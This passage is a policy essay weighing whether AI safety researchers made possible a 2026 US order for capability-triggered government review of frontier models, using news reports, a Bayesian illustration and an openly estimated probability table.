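The events around the order suggest the opposite. In mid-April Anthropic publicly judged Claude Mythos too powerful for the general public. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) calls this a first and a wake-up call for many in government. CIO Dive describes the order as a "striking about-face" by an administration that had revoked its predecessor's reporting requirement on its first day. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) says the administration had spent its first year dismantling every meaningful AI safety effort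 it inherited. Officials who had set out to remove such rules changed course because of a test result from a company founded largely by people worried about AI safety.

They also had a testing program to build on. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department extended its voluntary pre-release tests to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. So a month before the order, five leading developers had agreed to let the government assess their models, in a program created because of concern about AI safety.

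The idea had been circulating in government for even longer. The 2023 order, since revoked, used a compute threshold but also described the models of concern partly by their abilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. President Biden signed it a month after Anthropic published its policy. Britain put "responsible capability scaling" on the program of its AI summit that November. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says that the 2026 order's structure closely mirrors its predecessor's. This is true of the early government review but less true of the trigger, which changed from a compute threshold to a test of cyber ability.

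A small calculation shows how much the confounding matters. Suppose someone starts out evenly divided on whether officials could have reached a capability trigger unaided. If they could have, perhaps there was a 60 percent chance of an order like this one by June 2026. If they couldn't have, the chance might still have been 40 percent, because others supplied the test results and the concept. By Bayes' rule, seeing the order then raises the probability that officials could have managed alone from 50 percent to

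0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60 percent.

If nobody had helped the officials, the 40 percent would have been about 5 percent, and the same order would have raised the probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 92 percent. The inputs are invented, but the order is much weaker evidence than it would have been in a country without safety researchers.

Some of the researchers' help was also replaceable. A model that can find thousands of software flaws will attract notice even if its developer doesn't test for that ability, because security companies and criminals will try it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that at least some of the administration's planning had begun before Mythos. In cybersecurity, the researchers may therefore have brought the trigger forward by months rather than decades. Biological weapons are different because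 few people can safely check whether a model gives good advice on making them, and someone who used that advice successfully would have no reason to tell the authorities in advance.

### Four answers

The author inferred the percentages in the table from this evidence, and they do not appear in any source. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the answer to the question above it is yes. The last column shows their product.

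| By the end of 2026, without safety researchers | Probability, given the row above | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators would have set some trigger for AI | 95% | 95% |
| At least one would have depended on a dangerous capability | 55% | 52% |
| It would have come before serious harm | 75% | 39% |
| It would have bound developers | 25% | 10% |

The first answer is very likely correct, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal and China's 2023 rules both contained triggers, and safety researchers apparently had little influence on either.

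The second answer, 55 percent, is a low-confidence estimate. Most of that probability comes from cybersecurity, where officials already had the skills, the motive and an agency to do the testing. For a set of triggers as broad as the companies', which also covers weapons advice and automated AI research, about 15 percent seems more reasonable. Bioweapons experts might have supplied the trigger for weapons advice on their own, but it is much harder to think of an existing regulator who would have set one for AI that speeds up AI research.

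For the third question, serious harm means an attack or accident that does billions of dollars of damage. Confidence is moderate. The 75 percent reflects less well on regulators than it seems to, because it applies only to worlds in which they had set a capability trigger by the end of 2026, which left little time for a disaster to come first. In worlds where they had no trigger by then, a disaster would be a likely reason for them to set one.

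The fourth answer is probably no, with moderate confidence, since even the order that followed this outside help left its review voluntary. However, developers can't stop the NSA from classifying a model as a covered frontier model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that this label "isn't voluntary at all", as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Handing the model over is still optional, and in August the NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The clearest enforceable measure that followed the order was a directive on fixing software flaws. It applies to civilian federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, and not to AI companies.

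Regulators can bind a developer without a capability threshold, as the Commerce Department did with its directive to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as a first for export controls. The US laws that require companies to set and follow capability thresholds are state laws. One of them, California's SB 53, followed the failure of SB 1047, which an arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had co-sponsored. That history suggests California would have been unlikely to pass SB 53 without the safety movement.

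Courts might have made some voluntary standard binding later. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found the lack of one negligent because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company that ignored a cheap, well-known test could face the same argument, but only after somebody had been harmed, and only if somebody had already developed the test.
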